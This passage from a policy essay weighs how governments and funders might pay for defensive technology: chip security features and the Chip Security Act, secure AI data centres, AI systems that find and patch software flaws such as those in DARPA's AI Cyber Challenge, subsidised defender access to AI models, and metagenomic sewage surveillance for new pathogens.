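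The reward is the extra profit that the company earns with the feature compared with what it would earn without it. If the government relaxes the controls for everyone, the reward disappears. Write A for the profit from extra access, C for the cost of the feature and q for the chance that the government will grant the same access anyway. The company will build the feature if:

(1 − q) × A ≥ C

If the profit is $900 million and the feature costs $300 million, the company should build the feature only if it thinks the chance of free access is below two-thirds. Until it builds the feature, each percentage point added to that chance is worth $9 million to the company, so lobbying on the scale that Banks describes would pay for itself even if it raised the chance by only one point.

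The Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that 25% would go to the United States. Aarne, Fist and Withers had instead wanted to trade easier access to China for security features. Once the government has sold that access for money, it has less to offer in return for safer chips.

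Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling H200s under these licences. A licence is worth nothing to a company that makes no sales under it, so even a government that keeps its promise can't guarantee the reward. The pneumococcal vaccine commitment, by contrast, had a buyer with its own budget.

Congress could also take the access away. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The January version of the bill would let Congress stop individual export licences by joint resolution. If a company expects a ban whatever it does, it gains nothing by making its chips more secure. A commitment written into law would be more credible than a promise from the Commerce Department, although Congress could still repeal it.

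### The Chip Security Act

A law can also require security features directly, whether or not companies find them profitable. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would do this. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Unnamed sources told Eastland that by 4 December, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one, and the final text was not public.

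The most recent detailed version available is Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June proposal to add the measure to the House defence bill. Eastland's sources say the bills changed very little in the final negotiations, but the deadlines and conditions below could still differ from those in the final law.

| Time after enactment | Duty or power of the Commerce Department |
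|---|---|
| Immediately | Start assessing possible mechanisms, their costs and incentives to adopt them |
| 210 days | Report its recommendations to Congress |
| 270 days | Propose regulations |
| One year | Require a security mechanism for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Report on possible improvements |
| Within two years of an assessment | May require the improvements |

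The department could accept regular audits at the customer's site, signed statements from an American company that keeps control of the chips, location checks based on signal delay, or another method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips. It could vary the requirements by region and company. It could also waive them, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

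The law would mostly create demand for features that already exist. The mechanisms due in the first year must use techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. The law also explicitly does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. A flexHEG enclosure that disables the chip when someone opens it goes well beyond these requirements. Later improvements could be stronger, but if the department took all the time allowed after its first assessment, they would not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

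Laiba Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the audits only have to be "periodic". A smuggler who knows the date of an inspection can borrow chips to fill the empty racks. Random visits would prevent this, and the department could require them in its regulations. These details matter because, under a mandate, a company has no reason to do more than the cheapest method the regulator accepts.

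The mandate would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. CBO also puts the cost of the bill's private-sector mandate below $214 million a year, but this covers only the cost of giving the department information. The estimate leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on the security mechanisms, because CBO does not count conditions on an export licence as a mandate.

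The bill includes a weak version of the 2024 idea. The department must include in its reports to Congress any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips with security mechanisms, and it must develop incentives for companies to adopt those mechanisms. Chip makers can't rely on a recommendation when they plan their next product, but Congress could turn one into a commitment.

### What the threat of a law achieved

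In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, the government had the same problem as the designers of the vaccine fund, who had to set terms without knowing the manufacturers' costs.

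On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It estimates chips' locations from signal delay and readings sent by the servers, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

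No fund paid Nvidia to do this. Nvidia made the announcement days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about smuggling, and while Congress was settling the defence bill. The bill's effect is hard to separate from the effects of the hearings and of a scandal over a suspected Chinese spy, which had led Huang to resign briefly. Still, the episode suggests that political pressure can get a dominant company to introduce an existing feature quickly.

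The software is not a complete solution. The servers send their readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and Nvidia loses sales if it finds that its customers are smugglers. The company also plans physical checks, but it has disclosed no penalties for customers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A funder could help at low cost by paying an independent laboratory to attack the software and publish the results.

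A free tool from Nvidia may also shrink the market for small firms that sell location software, such as Lucid Computing. A funder making an advance purchase of such software would now have to pay for something Nvidia's tool does not provide, such as proof that a customer can check without trusting Nvidia.

### Buying a secure data centre

Companies also need to protect their AI models from theft. A stolen model harms people besides its owner, because the thief can remove its safeguards, so companies are likely to spend less on protection than the public would want. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start, so a commitment made after the current building boom would have to fund expensive alterations.

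RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for facilities that only run finished models. The design aims for Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale, which means protection against the most advanced state attackers. It divides the system into separate parts and connects some of them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. A diode could, for example, let a new model enter a protected area but prevent a thief from sending it back out along the same link. Where the parts must exchange data, the design uses mathematically verified protocols.

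A secure data centre is easier to buy through an AMC than most verification tools, because computing already has a unit and a market price. A funder could pay a top-up for each hour that a customer rents a chip in a qualifying facility. If 5,000 chips are in use 80% of the time, they provide about 35 million chip-hours a year. A top-up of $1 an hour would then be worth $35 million a year and would repay $100 million of extra construction cost in about three years, ignoring interest and running costs. The customer would still pay the ordinary price, and would have a reason to reject a badly protected facility because its own model would be at risk.

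Security is harder to specify than the number of hours. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most commonly used standards were not written for AI training, although many of their controls still apply. A draft security guideline for AI data centres from NIST, the US standards agency, could be a starting point. But a company could follow every item on a checklist and still leave a security gap between two of the controls.

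Attack tests would be better evidence, and American intelligence agencies could make them more realistic than commercial testers could. But the agencies might keep their methods secret, so a company that failed could not check whether the verdict was fair. A mathematical proof of a protocol is easier to verify independently, but it covers only the design, not the staff or the factory.

The Institute for Progress wants American defence agencies, intelligence agencies and government research centres to agree on security guidelines and try them out in a government facility first. This order seems right because the government would learn what the protection costs and which tests work before it promised to pay private firms for meeting a standard. The government also has a use for such a facility, so the prototype would be worth building even if no AI company copied it.

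A government could start small, but even ten racks of advanced chips, at more than $3 million each, would cost over $30 million, excluding the building, guards and security engineering. Only a few buyers could place an order of this size, and the largest AI companies could build their own.

### Grants for what does not exist yet

For flexHEG, Ammann and Dalrymple recommend push funding of about $30 million over three years. They think no existing company has the right mix of skills, money and incentives, and that the market would be too slow to get the technology into the data centres of the next few years. The money could go to competing teams, as in a DARPA programme, or to a single non-profit created for the purpose. Competing teams could try different designs, but a single organisation could move faster.

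The programme would aim for a prototype that works in a realistic setting, and industry would then develop it into a product. Everyone could inspect the design for back doors, but competitors could also copy it, so private investors would have little reason to pay for the work.

Britain is also using push funding, through its £18 million (about $24 million) Hardware Security R&D Programme, which is close in size to the flexHEG proposal. Britain has fewer options than the United States because it can't offer Nvidia permission to export American chips. But a grant can't get a finished feature into a chip that Nvidia designs. Nvidia still needs an incentive to include it, through export access or a requirement in large purchase contracts.

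Aarne, Fist and Withers also proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. Entries would be simple to judge, because a contestant can demonstrate a working attack. The organisers would have to keep each flaw secret until the chip maker had fixed it, and a flaw in the hardware itself may be impossible to fix in chips already sold. The prize would also compete with other buyers, such as smugglers. A flaw that let a smuggler move 10,000 chips at a profit of $10,000 each would be worth $100 million to him, far more than any likely prize. The contest would therefore attract mainly researchers who would never sell to a smuggler, and the funder would have to assume that other people know of flaws they have not reported.

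## AI systems that find and fix software flaws

A company can usually fix a flaw in software it has already sold by sending out a corrected version, or patch. Finding flaws and writing patches is the area of defensive AI where a government has already paid for results. DARPA paid for them through the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US health research agency.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

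Each team built a system that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse) without human help. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024, and DARPA (2024) announced that the seven best would each get $2 million and a place in the final.

The final took place a year later. The fullest account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes finalists and people who helped run the contest. The organisers hid 63 flaws in real programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that no AI model could have seen the answers in training. The seven systems then worked for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models.

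| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 2 |
| A patch | 6 |
| A correct verdict on whether a reported flaw is real | 1 |
| Linking the submissions that concern the same flaw | 7 (or minus 7 if a link is wrong) |

The first three kinds of submission lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. If r is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate, the organisers multiplied its score on each task by:

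1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team that was wrong half the time kept 94% of its points, and one that was wrong 60% of the time kept 87%. This penalty was mild, but it decided second place. Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties, but lost 16.3 points and finished 8.7 behind. Team Atlanta won $4 million for first place, Trail of Bits $3 million for second, and Theori $1.5 million for third.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal they had found 37% and patched 25%. In the final they also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted, and patched 11. Zhang and colleagues instead count 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

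DARPA reports an average cost of $152 per task, but the *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task is any successful submission, including a verdict on someone else's report. The teams spent $359,000 in total and patched 54 flaws (43 planted and 11 real), or about $6,600 per patched flaw. This includes the cost of finding the flaws, and it is more than a single team would need to spend, because several teams often patched the same flaw.

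### Why the target was testable

A computer can check that an input triggers a flaw, that the same input no longer triggers it after the patch, and that the patched program still passes its ordinary tests. The organisers also knew where they had planted the flaws. They tested each patch against the triggering inputs that every other team had submitted, so the contestants attacked each other's work at no extra cost. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers also checked the patches by hand after the contest.

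DARPA's earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, had a weaker scoring system. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor's claim that, in a simulation, an entry that did nothing would have come third. Such an entry would have scored zero in the AI Cyber Challenge.

DARPA first announced that it had planted 70 flaws, but later corrected the number to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%. A payment that required finding 80% of the flaws would have been due under the corrected count but not the original one.

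The contest also rewarded reliability more than invention. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, mainly because its closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through. Standard fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, could find 34 of the 63 flaws under ideal conditions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. A funder who wants a usable tool may be satisfied with a contest like this, but one who is paying for new methods would need a contest with harder flaws.

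### What the score missed

A patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two ordinary AI coding agents the planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them. Claude Code's patches passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but human reviewers found that 20 of these patches were wrong. The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and reviewers found that 26 were wrong. Some patches stopped a program from running forever by limiting the number of steps instead of fixing the faulty loop. Another made an image library draw the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

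Accuracy varied widely among the finalists. Team Atlanta's patches were 84% accurate, while those from Theori, which came third, were 32% accurate, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. A volunteer who received two bad patches for every good one would probably stop reading them.

The planted flaws also seem to have been easier to repair than real ones. Teams patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, but only 61% of the real ones by DARPA's count, or 48% by Zhang and colleagues' count.

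The score did not depend on cost either. Team Atlanta used about $103,000 of its budget, or roughly $260 a point, while Trail of Bits (2025) says it spent $181 a point. Neither team designed its system for a volunteer with one computer.

Above all, nobody had to persuade a program's maintainers (who look after its code) to accept a patch. In Higgins' *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, describes working with existing projects as the tricky last step.

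DARPA tried to encourage adoption after the contest. It required finalists to release their systems as open-source software, according to Team Atlanta's paper *ATLANTIS* (2025), and four did so on the day of the results. DARPA and ARPA-H also added $1.4 million in prizes, available only to teams that had used their technology in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). That was about 6% of the prize money from the two rounds and this extra fund, so the contest paid mostly for performance in the rounds.

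Zhang and colleagues identify the systems' heavy computing needs as a barrier to adoption, and a follow-up project, OSS-CRS, has started to address it. Trail of Bits has since started working with OpenAI on open-source security, using OpenAI's Codex and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. By April 2026, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview was finding serious flaws in every major operating system. DARPA may have sped up the field, but AI companies would probably have built strong systems for finding flaws without a prize.

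### Paying for each accepted patch

A funder could pay for patches that people use. For example, it could list 500 critical open-source projects and pay $5,000 each time a maintainer accepts a patch for a serious flaw. Acceptance is a better trigger for payment than automatic tests, because wrong patches can pass the tests. Of 53 Claude Code patches that passed automatic tests, 20 were wrong. If the funder had paid $5,000 for each of the 53, it would have spent $100,000 on the wrong ones.

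The first problem is that firms would choose the easy work. If an easy patch costs $500 to produce and a hard one $20,000, a firm paid $5,000 for either has no financial reason to attempt a hard one. The funder could pay more for fixing more dangerous flaws, but the firm shouldn't rate the danger itself. When independent reviewers assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, they confirmed that rating for only 62%.

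A firm could also split one repair into several patches. Five of the planted flaws in the DARPA final were the same mistake, repeated in one large function, and some systems fixed all five with a single patch. A firm paid per patch would have submitted five patches instead. The organisers avoided this by crediting only the smallest set of patches that fixed everything, and a contract could copy that rule.

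Overloaded maintainers are a bigger obstacle. The file-transfer tool curl used to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended the scheme in January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-generated reports. AI models have since improved, and the problem is now too many good reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the team behind the encryption library OpenSSL went from receiving about nine security messages a month to receiving 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

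Paying for each accepted patch would make this worse. Suppose a firm can produce a patch for $50 and maintainers accept only 5% of them. At $5,000 per accepted patch, each submission earns the firm $250 on average, a $200 profit, so it will send as many as it can. If each review takes two hours, maintainers spend 40 hours reviewing for every patch they accept.

If the firm has to pay the maintainer a $300 review fee for each submission, it loses money unless maintainers accept at least 7% of its patches. A firm with an 80% acceptance rate would still earn $3,650 per submission. The maintainer should get the same fee for accepting or rejecting a patch, so that the payment doesn't influence the decision. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme that is meant to create a clearinghouse for flaw reports. If it works, it could remove duplicates before anyone has to review them.

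The third problem is that someone could plant a flaw and then collect the money for fixing it. This worry is realistic. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) reports that a contributor using the name Jia Tan tried to hide a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The funder could pay only for flaws in code older than the offer, since a project's history shows the date of each line. This would still cover many flaws, such as a 27-year-old one that Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD.

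However, the cut-off would exclude new code, where a quick fix protects the most people. OpenAI found three flaws in Chrome within days of their introduction. For new code, the funder could instead pay a security firm a fixed yearly fee to check each change, which would give nobody a reason to create flaws.

A patch does nothing until people install it. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) reports that American hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment. Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, so the danger to those hospitals may rise in the meantime. The funder could hold back half the payment until the software's main distributors ship the patched version, but that would not ensure that hospitals install it.

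### Cheaper access for defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI subsidise defence by making their own models cheaper for defensive use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offers organisations that run critical software up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at attacking software. The partners include Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

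The credits helped organisations find flaws much faster than volunteers could fix them. By 22 May 2026, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic said many reports were recent and it had probably missed some patches in its count. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details.

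*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a November count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had reported 4,866, and maintainers had fixed only 217. The usual 90 days for fixing a flaw had long passed for everything Anthropic reported by May.

Companies that can edit their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product, used a less powerful model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The difference suggests that open-source projects lack people more than they lack AI.

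In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (3 September 2026), OpenAI pledged $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support through its Daybreak programme, and aims for defenders to use this support within six months. It gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. The pledge probably costs OpenAI much less than $1 billion because, according to IFP, AI companies sell their models' output at a profit.

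OpenAI also pays for some of the missing labour. Under *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers check every finding before it reaches a maintainer and help write the patches, while maintainers decide which patches to accept. In the first round, covering 19 projects, they found hundreds of problems and had dozens of patches accepted.

Unlike an AMC, which is open to any firm with a qualifying product, Glasswing and Daybreak subsidise only their sponsors' models. A start-up with a better patching tool gets no promise of a market from either and has to compete with free or nearly free products. It can also infer little about demand in three years from six months of credits.

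An opinion piece in Mint warns that customers may become locked in to one company's tools. It also criticizes AI companies for selling protection from dangers they help create, and asks whether they should be liable when their AI agents find a flaw that attackers exploit before anyone can patch it.

A funder could offer defenders such as water companies vouchers to spend on any tool that passed regular tests its developers had not seen. This would keep the benefit for defenders and still give rival developers a market. The companies would pay a small share of the price themselves, perhaps a tenth.

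### Who does not already pay

Much of the market needs no subsidy. IBM and Red Hat have put $5 billion into Lightwell, a service that fixes open-source code for business customers and shares the fixes with the original projects. ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat report hundreds of open source fixes* describes more than 400 fixes for previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, had produced over 2,000 patches for 500 projects by June 2026, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). A fund that paid for patches to the same libraries would mostly pay for work that companies already finance.

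The gaps are among people with no security budget. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. DARPA's final included libxml2, which many applications use to read data files. Its original maintainer stepped down a month after the final, following years of work for little income. He was one of the people who would have had to review patches from the AI systems that competed to repair his code.

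Small hospitals, water companies and local governments are the other main group. IFP explains that start-ups prefer to sell to large companies, which buy many licences at once, whereas these organisations are poor and scattered. Their total demand may be large, but each sale is too small to be worth much effort. A top-up payment for tools sold to these organisations would address this directly, and would be less likely to pay for something that would have happened anyway.

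IFP prefers grants. Its Operation Patchlight would spend $2.4 billion over three years, with $1.4 billion for finding and fixing flaws in open-source code and $1 billion for companies and non-profits that build tools for critical infrastructure. AI companies would add at least $1 billion worth of free or cheap AI a year for five years. Grants suit the open-source part because it includes reviewing patches, and a reviewer who rejects a bad patch does useful work that a per-patch contract would not reward. The case for funding the tools with grants is weaker, since a hospital can tell whether a tool installs its updates faster.

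In its August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress also proposes the "Great Refactor", in which AI would translate hundreds of millions of lines of critical code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. A translation is easier to specify than general security, because a tester can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The specification would need to limit Rust's "unsafe" mode, which switches off some of the protection, or a firm could translate everything into that mode and still be paid. The funder would also need to pay someone to maintain the new version, because a volunteer who knows only the old language couldn't.

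## Pathogen detection and other biological defences

A software company can patch a flaw within days of learning about it, but developing even a fast vaccine takes most of a year. The damage from a new virus therefore depends heavily on how early someone notices it.

Most surveillance can find only the pathogens it looks for. A PCR test uses probes that bind to the genetic code of one chosen pathogen, so it is cheap and sensitive but misses anything its designers didn't expect. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wastewater network covers more than 100 million people and tests for a list of named pathogens. SecureBio, a Massachusetts non-profit that looks for new diseases in sewage, describes the delay this can cause in *Metagenomics*. An outbreak of a new mpox strain began in September 2023, scientists identified the strain four months later, and the first validated PCR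 test for it appeared in August 2024.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample. A laboratory breaks the DNA and RNA into short fragments, a machine sequences each one, and software compares the resulting "reads" with databases of known organisms. In principle, this can reveal a virus that nobody has seen before. The method has historically been slower and more expensive than PCR, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), because a virus makes up a tiny part of the sample. In a week when 1% of a city's residents catch Covid-19, only about one read in 7.7 million from its sewage comes from the virus.

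### Telling a threat from the background

That estimate comes from *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses*, by the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is now part of SecureBio. The Observatory wrote software to find viruses that someone has modified. A modified virus has a seam where the original genome meets the inserted part, so the software looks for reads that match a known virus well on one side and poorly on the other. Sequencing also joins unrelated fragments by accident, so the software flags a seam only when it appears twice.

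The Observatory tried this on 35 billion pairs of reads from sewage and got 14 flags. Eight were accidental joins, five came from gaps in the reference databases, and one was an engineered sequence, a harmless laboratory tool derived from HIV. When one sighting was enough to raise a flag, the software raised about 12,000. Sewage samples from a second laboratory produced 64 flags in 25 billion pairs, so the number of false alarms depends partly on who prepares the samples.

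A natural virus that has jumped from animals may have no seam where genetic sequences were joined. Looking for sequences that become more common from week to week would also catch natural viruses. But the mix of sequences in sewage varies a lot anyway, so this approach works best with large, stable sites and a long record of past samples.

So far, AI models have mainly saved labour. SecureBio (2026) gives them the flagged reads, a search tool and written criteria, which has cut the work of its human reviewers by about 80%. IFP expects AI to do more. In its scenario, one model picks out unusual sequences, another predicts the shape of the protein each would produce, and an AI agent alerts a person if a protein resembles the one that influenza uses to enter cells. A funder can specify how good the alarm must be and let suppliers choose how much AI to use, without having to decide whether this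 approach will work.

### A specification in four numbers

| Requirement | Published result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people infected at the alert | 0.2% | Simulation |
| Time from sample to alert | 14 days usually, 7 at best | Actual operation |
| False alarms | 13 flags in 35 billion read pairs, before human review | One laboratory's sewage |
| Cost per week | About $29,000 | Estimate for the simulated system |

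The Observatory's 0.2% is the median share of people who would catch an engineered virus before the alert, if people shed it as they shed the Covid-19 virus. In a city of a million, that is 2,000 people. In one simulated outbreak in ten, the share was 0.5% or more. According to a comment on *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses With Metagenomic Sequencing*, ten times as much sequencing would reduce the median to about 0.02%.

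Sequencing can be much more sensitive for a known virus. In *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing*, Poretsky et al. report finding measles in Chicago-area sewage. SecureBio says the virus came from a single case among more than a million people, but that nobody knows how many other cases the network missed.

The cost of detecting a virus before it has infected a given share of people varies widely. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues used data from three American sewage studies to estimate the yearly cost at one site of detecting a virus like the Covid-19 virus. Detecting it before 1% of people had caught it would cost $144,000, $271,000 or $11.8 million, depending on the study. At 0.01%, the estimates were about $2 million, $8 million and over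 $1 billion. Differences in the sewers and laboratory methods probably explain much of the variation. Norovirus, which spreads through faeces, would cost only $52,200 to $141,000 to detect at 1%.

A supplier shouldn't have to guarantee that it will detect a virus before a given share of people are infected, because it controls neither the sewers nor the virus, and nobody could check the guarantee before a real outbreak. The contract could instead require the supplier to detect a set number of virus particles per litre of sewage. The funder would then bear the risk that a real virus is harder to find.

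Speed matters about as much as sensitivity. If infections double every three days, they grow 25-fold during a 14-day wait for results but only double during a three-day wait. Cutting the wait from 14 days to three therefore reduces the number of people infected by the time of the alert by a factor of nearly 13, a larger reduction than sequencing ten times as much would achieve.

The contract should count as false alarms only alerts that reach a health department. At the rate of the first laboratory, a system that reads 25 billion pairs a week would raise about ten flags a week, and reviewers could dismiss nearly all of them. The contract also must not penalise the supplier for correctly detecting harmless things, such as the foreign vaccine strain of mumps that SecureBio found downstream of an international airport, probably from a traveller vaccinated shortly before flying. Losing money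 for such reports would give the supplier a reason not to report anything unusual.

Even a very good service will raise mostly false alarms. If a dangerous outbreak occurs once in ten years and the service raises one false alert a year, ten of every eleven alerts will be false. The health department therefore needs a cheap first response, such as taking a second sample.

### Why a subscription fits

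A supplier paid per sample would do as little sequencing on each as it could get away with, and one paid per read would sequence whatever was easiest to collect. Payment per outbreak detected would be worse, because few firms could wait long enough to be paid. If a serious outbreak came once in 20 years and the service cost $1.5 million a year, the supplier would need at least $30 million at the end, before interest.

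A subscription avoids this, as England's does for antibiotics that doctors try not to use. The supplier would get a regular fee for sampling agreed sites and reporting the results within an agreed time. A multi-year contract would also protect the record of past samples that some detection methods need.

The buyer would almost certainly be a government. IFP wants the data to be public within 24 hours of sequencing so that companies and researchers can build better detection tools. Once the data are free, nobody else has much reason to pay for them.

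### Drills with spiked samples

A buyer can test the service by secretly adding a harmless engineered virus to some samples. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Testing Genetic Engineering Detection with Spike-Ins* describes an early version of this test. The Observatory's partners at the University of Missouri split one sewage sample into four and added a different HIV-derived particle to each of three. The software flagged those three but not the fourth. It caught between 79% and 89% of the reads that contained a seam, slightly better than in simulation.

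The test was easier than detecting a real outbreak would be. In the weakest spiked sample, about one read pair in two million came from the added virus. That is nearly four times the share the Observatory would expect if 1% of people had caught a virus like SARS-CoV-2 that week. A useful drill would test detection at 0.1%, where about one read pair in 77 million would come from the virus. The Observatory also doesn't report hiding from the analysts which samples contained the virus, which a contract would have to require.

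Drills can also show whether a supplier is sequencing less than it agreed to. The Observatory's $1.5 million-a-year system would read 25 billion pairs a week. If one in 77 million came from the virus, that would be about 325 pairs, of which only about 1.2%, or four, would contain a recognisable seam. The system needs two such pairs to detect the virus, so it would have about a 90% chance of detecting it that week. A supplier that secretly read only 10 billion pairs would have a 46% chance and would save about $470,000 a year.

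With 12 drills a year, the dishonest supplier would miss about five more than an honest one, so each miss would have to cost it about $90,000 to cancel out the saving. A supplier that missed every drill would then lose over $1 million a year, more than two-thirds of the yearly cost of the system, and an honest supplier would still lose about $110,000 a year through bad luck. The funder would spend less by counting the reads in the published data and using drills for faults that a count can't reveal, such as poor laboratory work or careless analysis.

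The choice of test virus matters even more. Laboratories can buy panels of probes that pull known viruses out of a sample. Grimm and colleagues estimate that a respiratory panel makes it 24 to 29 times cheaper to detect a virus like the Covid-19 virus at 0.01%, but it may make unknown viruses harder to find. If every drill used a well-known virus, a supplier using panels could pass them all and win on price with a service that might miss the unknown viruses the funder was worried about. The tester should therefore use a new sequence in each drill, and some of these sequences should be ones that no commercial panel covers.

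Those sequences must also stay secret because they could help an attacker. For the same reason, the Observatory has not released its code or said which viruses its software detects least well. A funder could publish the required sensitivity and speed, but not the test set.

An independent tester could build on existing work. *Implementation and Early Outcomes of Laboratory Proficiency Testing Program* (2026) describes how Dutcher and colleagues at the Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene sent spiked sewage to 38 laboratories, mostly state public health laboratories in the CDC's network. For the same virus in the same sewage, the laboratories' PCR results differed by a factor of about 100. Some laboratories had made unit conversion errors. Most got similar results when they repeated their own measurements, which suggests that payment should depend on whether a laboratory finds the virus rather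 than on how much it reports. The tester would also have to control when laboratories test the samples, since the amount of influenza and Covid-19 virus in them fell by an average of 30% within a week.

The Wisconsin programme tests PCR, which is easier than sequencing. In an earlier comparison (Wilhelm et al., 2023, *Interlaboratory comparison using inactivated SARS-CoV-2 variants as a feasible tool*), every PCR laboratory detected the virus in every spiked sample, but sequencing needed more than 100 copies per millilitre to identify variants.

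An alert is only useful if somebody acts on it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) argues that past efforts focused on alerts and neglected the response. In some drills, the tester could tell health officials that the virus was planted only after they had decided how to respond. Their response should not affect the supplier's fee, because the supplier doesn't control the officials.

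### Who pays now

The CDC already collects samples suitable for metagenomic sequencing. Its traveller programme takes nasal swabs and aircraft wastewater, and commercial laboratories send it clinical samples that tested negative for known pathogens. But IFP says the CDC's money is restricted to targeted tests, which leaves metagenomic sequencing largely unfunded. The president's 2026 budget proposed a Biothreat Radar Detection System, and IFP wants it to centre on sequencing.

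IFP's plan would cost $80 million a year:

| Samples | Yearly cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports | $44 million | Alert before 0.015% of air travellers are infected |
| Aircraft wastewater at six airports | $10 million | Alert before 0.04% of travellers are infected |
| Clinical samples that test negative for known pathogens | $26 million | Quick detection of diseases with a fast onset |

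These percentages come from simulations and refer to travellers, so they are not comparable with the Observatory's 0.2% of a city. IFP estimates that the whole effort, including better analysis tools, would cost up to $100 million a year. It does not propose paying by results, but the CDC could buy part of the system that way. Aircraft wastewater would be a sensible place to start because it involves only six sites. SecureBio's early results also suggest that human viruses make up a much larger share of the genetic material in aircraft wastewater than in city sewage.

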